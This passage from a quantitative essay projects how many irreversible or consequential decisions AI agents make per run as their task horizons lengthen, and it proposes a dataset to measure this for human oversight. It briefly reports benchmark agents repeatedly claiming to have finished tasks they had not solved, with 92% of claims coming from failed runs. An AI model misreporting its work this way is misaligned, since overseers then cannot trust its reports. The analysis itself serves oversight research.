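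The 0.07% and 7.2% figures come from the same 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, so they differ a hundredfold only because their definitions differ. The 7.2% is too broad because it includes many harmless actions. The 0.07% counts refusals, which mostly measure bad choices and so leave out other consequential decisions. Trębacz and colleagues explain that the reviewer approves risky actions the user explicitly requested, so a requested deletion would count as a consequential decision but not as a refusal.

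The largest share comes from *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026), which applied an approval rule to recorded benchmark runs by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In 1,209 runs without an attack, the rule would have required approval for 1,904 of 8,761 calls, or 21.7%. A simpler rule requiring approval before every write would have covered 1,895 calls, so 21.7% is close to the share of all calls that change state.

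The 0.8% figure fits the working definition best of the four because it is based on judging whether the agent can undo each action. It still misses some decisions and counts others more than once, so the true number could be higher or lower than 2.5.

### From the horizon's doubling time to the count's

If the horizon doubles every D months, a horizon of h₀ grows to h₀ × 2^(t/D) after t months. If the number of decisions is proportional to task length to the power b, and agents always work on tasks at their horizon, then

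N(t) = N₀ × 2^(bt/D)

The count therefore doubles every D/b months. With a four-month doubling time, it grows by a factor of 2^(3b) per year.

| Growth exponent | Doubling time of the count | Growth per year | Growth as the horizon rose from 60 to 320 minutes | Decisions in a 12-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 27 months | 1.4-fold | 1.3-fold | 3.4 |
| 0.61 | 6.6 months | 3.6-fold | 2.8-fold | 8.7 |
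| 1 | 4 months | 8-fold | 5.3-fold | 19 |
| 1.3 | 3.1 months | 15-fold | 8.8-fold | 35 |

The exponent is 0.15 if decisions grow only as fast as the number of applications a task involves, and 0.61 if they remain a constant share of actions. An exponent of 1 means decisions grow in proportion to task length. The 1.3 comes from the invented example in which agents need wider access on longer tasks. The last column is calculated from the baseline of 2.5 decisions at 1.6 hours, so all the uncertainty about the definition carries over to its figures.

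METR's January 2026 estimates show the horizon rising from 60 to 320 minutes during 2025. Nobody counted the consequential decisions in those runs, so the fourth column is a reconstruction and can't confirm any of the exponents. An investigator could test the exponents by giving one agent one-hour and five-hour tasks of the same kind. The average counts should differ by a factor of about 1.3 if the exponent is 0.15 and about 5 if it is 1.

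The higher exponents require a large increase in the share of actions that are consequential. If actions grow as task length to the power 0.61, that share has to rise 4.5-fold between a two-minute task and a 1.6-hour task for the number of consequential decisions to grow in proportion to length. An exponent of 1.3 requires a 14-fold rise. At that exponent, if the long task contains 2.5 consequential decisions, the short one would contain 0.017 on average, or one in every 60 tasks. That is possible if the short tasks are mostly edits to local files, but the difference would then reflect the kind of task as much as its length.

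An exponent b below 1 makes the projection less sensitive to errors in the horizon. If the horizon is wrong by a factor of x, the count is wrong by a factor of x^b. The 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6's horizon, 5.3 to 66 hours, spans a factor of about 12, but the resulting range in the count spans a factor of 4.7 if b is 0.61.

### Changing one assumption at a time

With an exponent of 0.61, the projected count per run grows 3.6-fold per year. The table changes one input at a time and holds the others fixed.

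| Change | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Horizon doubles every 196 days, or every 89 | 2.2-fold or 5.7-fold |
| Exponent for actions is 0.34, or 0.67 | 2.0-fold or 4.0-fold |
| Every task has the same number of decisions, or b is 1.3 | None or 15-fold |
| Irreversible share doubles each year at every task length | 7.1-fold |
| New agents take 40% fewer actions each year on the same tasks | 2.1-fold |
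| Users' tasks stay the same length, or lengthen 1.5-fold every four months | None or 2.1-fold |
| Actions adjusted for unfinished work, making the exponent 0.74 | 4.7-fold |

The projected counts vary most with how the share of consequential decisions changes as tasks lengthen. Zhai and colleagues treat their reversibility ratio as a structural property of the task, set by its tools and known before the run begins, so an agent with the same tools would have the same ratio on short and long tasks. But the ratio doesn't reflect how often the agent calls each tool, which can change with task length.

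Waghmare and Sufi's runs averaged only 7.2 calls, with 1.6 approval points. A 318-action run would have 69 approval points if the number grows in proportion to the run's length, but still only 1.6 if each task has a fixed number. We can't tell from their data which assumption is better for long tasks.

The irreversible share can also change over time at a given task length. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, found that action tools' share of downloads was roughly doubling each year. If the irreversible share rose as quickly, the count's yearly growth factor would double. This is more of an upper scenario than a forecast, because 90% of the downloads were for software development, where most actions are easy to undo. Payment tools could have a larger effect because, as UK AISI notes, many of them handle cryptocurrency, and those transactions may be impossible to reverse.

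The exponent for actions may not apply to software work. *Beyond pass@1* (2026), a framework for measuring agent reliability, records the human time for a task separately from the number of tool calls a correct solution should take, because a pilot study found that the two can diverge substantially between domains. Outside software, METR found similar exponential trends but very different horizons, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude. A twelve-hour horizon on software is therefore not a reason to expect agents to complete twelve-hour expense claims or procurement jobs.

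The projection also treats a change of agent as if it were only a change in task length. On the same OSWorld 2.0 tasks, Opus 4.7 took 318 actions and its successor, Opus 4.8, took 191 while completing more of them. If actions fell by the same 40% every year, growth would drop from 3.6-fold to 2.1-fold. Such large reductions may not continue, and with batching the fall between the same two models was only 19%. They also might not reduce the number of consequential decisions. If the newer agent skips unnecessary clicks but still submits one claim, the consequential share of its actions rises and the count stays the same.

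### The length of the tasks users assign

The evidence is clearest against the assumption that users assign tasks as long as the horizon allows. Anthropic describes a "deployment overhang", in which models can handle more autonomy than people give them. For example, the median Claude Code run hardly lengthened while the horizon grew. If the tasks behind those runs also stayed the same length, a longer horizon would add no decisions to the typical run.

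Anthropic's staff provide an intermediate case. Between August and December 2025, the average number of human interventions per Claude Code session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Suppose each session contained the same amount of work and every intervention started a new run. Runs per session then fell from 6.4 to 4.3, and each run contained about 1.5 times as much work. The horizon would have doubled in the same four months. If work per run kept growing at the same rate, the count per run would grow 2.1-fold a year with an exponent of 0.61.

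These staff are experienced users at the company that makes the model, so most people are probably slower to hand over longer tasks. Each session may also contain more work than before, in which case the work per run rose faster than this calculation suggests.

### Failed runs

The baseline comes mostly from failed runs, since Opus 4.7 completed only 14% of the tasks. Adjusting its action count for unfinished work changes the projection less than the share of consequential actions or users' habits do. But the adjustment assumes that this share is the same in failed and successful runs.

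*Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026) gives a reason to doubt this. When a command-line agent claims to have finished, the benchmark's software checks the result and sends the agent back to work if the result is wrong. GPT-6 Astra averaged 24 completion claims per unsolved run, GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 17, and MiniMax M3 averaged 58. Across all models, 92% of completion claims came from runs that never passed the check.

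If each claim meant sending a finished report to a client, one of Astra's failed runs would contain 24 irreversible messages, and a run that succeeded at the first attempt would contain one. But without the automatic check, the first false claim would probably end the run. Astra made its first claim after a median of seven minutes, out of the three hours allowed, so many runs would be short and contain a single bad submission.

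Failed runs can also contain too few decisions, because some end before the agent reaches them. For particular challenges, OSWorld 2.0 labels whether an agent handled the challenge, failed because of it, or never properly faced it. Nobody appears to have applied similar labels to consequential decisions, so it is unknown whether counts from failed runs are too high or too low. The safest estimate would use only completed runs, but that would require stronger agents that complete many more of the long tasks.

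### Tasks of several weeks

METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) acknowledged that measuring stronger models would require longer tasks. Until METR has those tasks, any projection of horizons beyond about 16 hours relies on a trend that nobody can check.

Forecasts of the trend have also gone out of date quickly. In January 2026, Planned Obsolescence gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the longest software horizon at the end of the year, with an 80th percentile of 40 hours. Opus 4.6 reached an estimated twelve hours in February, and Planned Obsolescence raised its year-end guess to over 100 hours. Raising the horizon from 24 hours to 100 increases the projected count per run 2.4-fold if the exponent is 0.61 and 4.2-fold if it is 1.

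The author's argument that long projects split into shorter tasks also casts doubt on time horizons of several weeks. An agent that could reliably do 80-hour tasks might make steady progress on a project of any size with enough planning and record-keeping, so its horizon in one person's working time could rise extremely fast. A colleague at METR suggested measuring the horizon by the calendar time a large team would need, which would rise more slowly because the team can work on many parts at once. The author doubts that projects divide this cleanly, because people benefit from understanding the whole project, and splitting up a six-month project might itself take two months.

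If long projects do divide into separate tasks, an exponent measured on shorter tasks will underestimate how many decisions the projects contain. With an exponent of 0.61 and the baseline of 2.5, an 80-hour task contains about 28 consequential decisions, and an 800-hour project on the same curve contains about 110. If the project is instead ten separate 80-hour tasks, the total is about 280, not counting any decisions about how to fit them together. Once a project consisted of many parts, its count would grow in proportion to its length, even though the count within each part would grow more slowly than that part's length.

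### Typical runs, the longest runs and the total

The baseline describes a long run. If 0.8% of actions are consequential decisions, a run of 318 actions would contain two or three, but most runs would contain none. Claude Code averaged about ten actions per prompt in Anthropic's study of 400,000 sessions, which gives 0.08 consequential decisions per prompt. The coding agents on GitHub's servers averaged 45.6 tool calls per run, which gives 0.36 per run.

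The total number of decisions depends on how many runs are short and how many are long. Suppose a service has a million runs a year, of which 1,000 are long runs averaging 2.5 decisions each and the rest are short runs averaging 0.08. The short runs contribute about 80,000 decisions and the long runs 2,500. If the count per long run grows 3.6-fold in a year and nothing else changes, the long runs contribute about 8,900 and the total rises by 8%. After a second year of the same growth, the long runs would contribute about 32,000, and the total would be 35% higher than at the start.

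Growth in the number of users can easily outweigh this. If the number of users doubled, as Claude Code's did in early 2026, and each person used the agent as before, the total number of consequential decisions would double. The count per run can also rise without the total rising, if users merge several short runs into one.

The count per run matters to someone deciding whether to leave an agent unattended, because it is the number of consequential decisions the agent will make before anyone checks. An insurer or regulator would care more about the total across all runs.

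### A dataset that would replace the assumptions

A direct measurement would need complete runs on tasks that people have timed, with a record of every change the agent made and a judgment about whether the agent could undo it. Within each kind of work, the tasks should range from a few minutes to at least 16 hours, and some should contain several irreversible steps in sequence. Researchers would have to simulate the banks, mail systems and customers involved so that agents could take those steps safely.

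Researchers should also record each task's required length, which Wang, Bai and colleagues define as the smallest number of effective actions an ideal agent would need to complete the task. Comparing this with the number of actions the agent actually takes would show how much of the growth comes from retries. Running several generations of models on the same tasks would show how the count changes as agents improve.

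The log should group retries and bulk actions under the decision that caused them. This is difficult because a model writes its request anew each time, as Wang and colleagues point out in their study of failed runs. A second attempt at the same payment may differ in wording or form, so software that looks for identical requests may miss it. Annotators would have to match requests by their intended effect.

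Waghmare and Sufi's system is a starting point for tagging. It has five classes, from R0 for calls that only read to R4 for effects such as disclosing information to outsiders, and it considers a call's arguments as well as the tool. An action counts as exactly reversible only if a full record of the earlier state exists, the agent can restore that state without help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. Even then, restoration can do damage. In one of their database tests, deleting a table that the agent had created made the database look as it had before the agent acted, but also erased a row that someone else had added to the table later.

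Tags like these need independent checks. One of the two authors reviewed a sample of the system's draft labels, mostly by approving ratings that an AI had proposed, and only 75 of the 148 ratings matched the drafts. The reviewer chose a higher class in 67 cases and a lower one in six, often because of different assumptions about who might see a change or who could reverse it. If the dataset included every tag and the reason for it, other researchers could apply their own threshold instead of accepting a single share. Annotators should also mark decisions that the agent faced and declined, or never reached.

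Estimating the exponent would take a manageable number of runs. If counts vary only by chance, observing about 50 consequential decisions on two-minute tasks and 50 on 1.6-hour tasks would give the exponent to within 0.1, with 95% confidence. At the baseline rates, this would take about 210 short runs and 20 long ones. Differences between tasks would increase the number of runs needed, and so would testing intermediate lengths to check whether the count follows a power law.

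This would give the average count N(h) for a task of each length, but the average for deployed agents also depends on what people ask them to do:

average decisions per run = Σ p(h) × N(h)

Here p(h) is the share of deployed runs on tasks of length h, and the sum covers all lengths. Estimating p(h) requires records that group calls by run, which Anthropic does not have for its public API. For coding agents, the GitHub logs contain complete runs, so annotators would mainly have to estimate how long each task would take a person.
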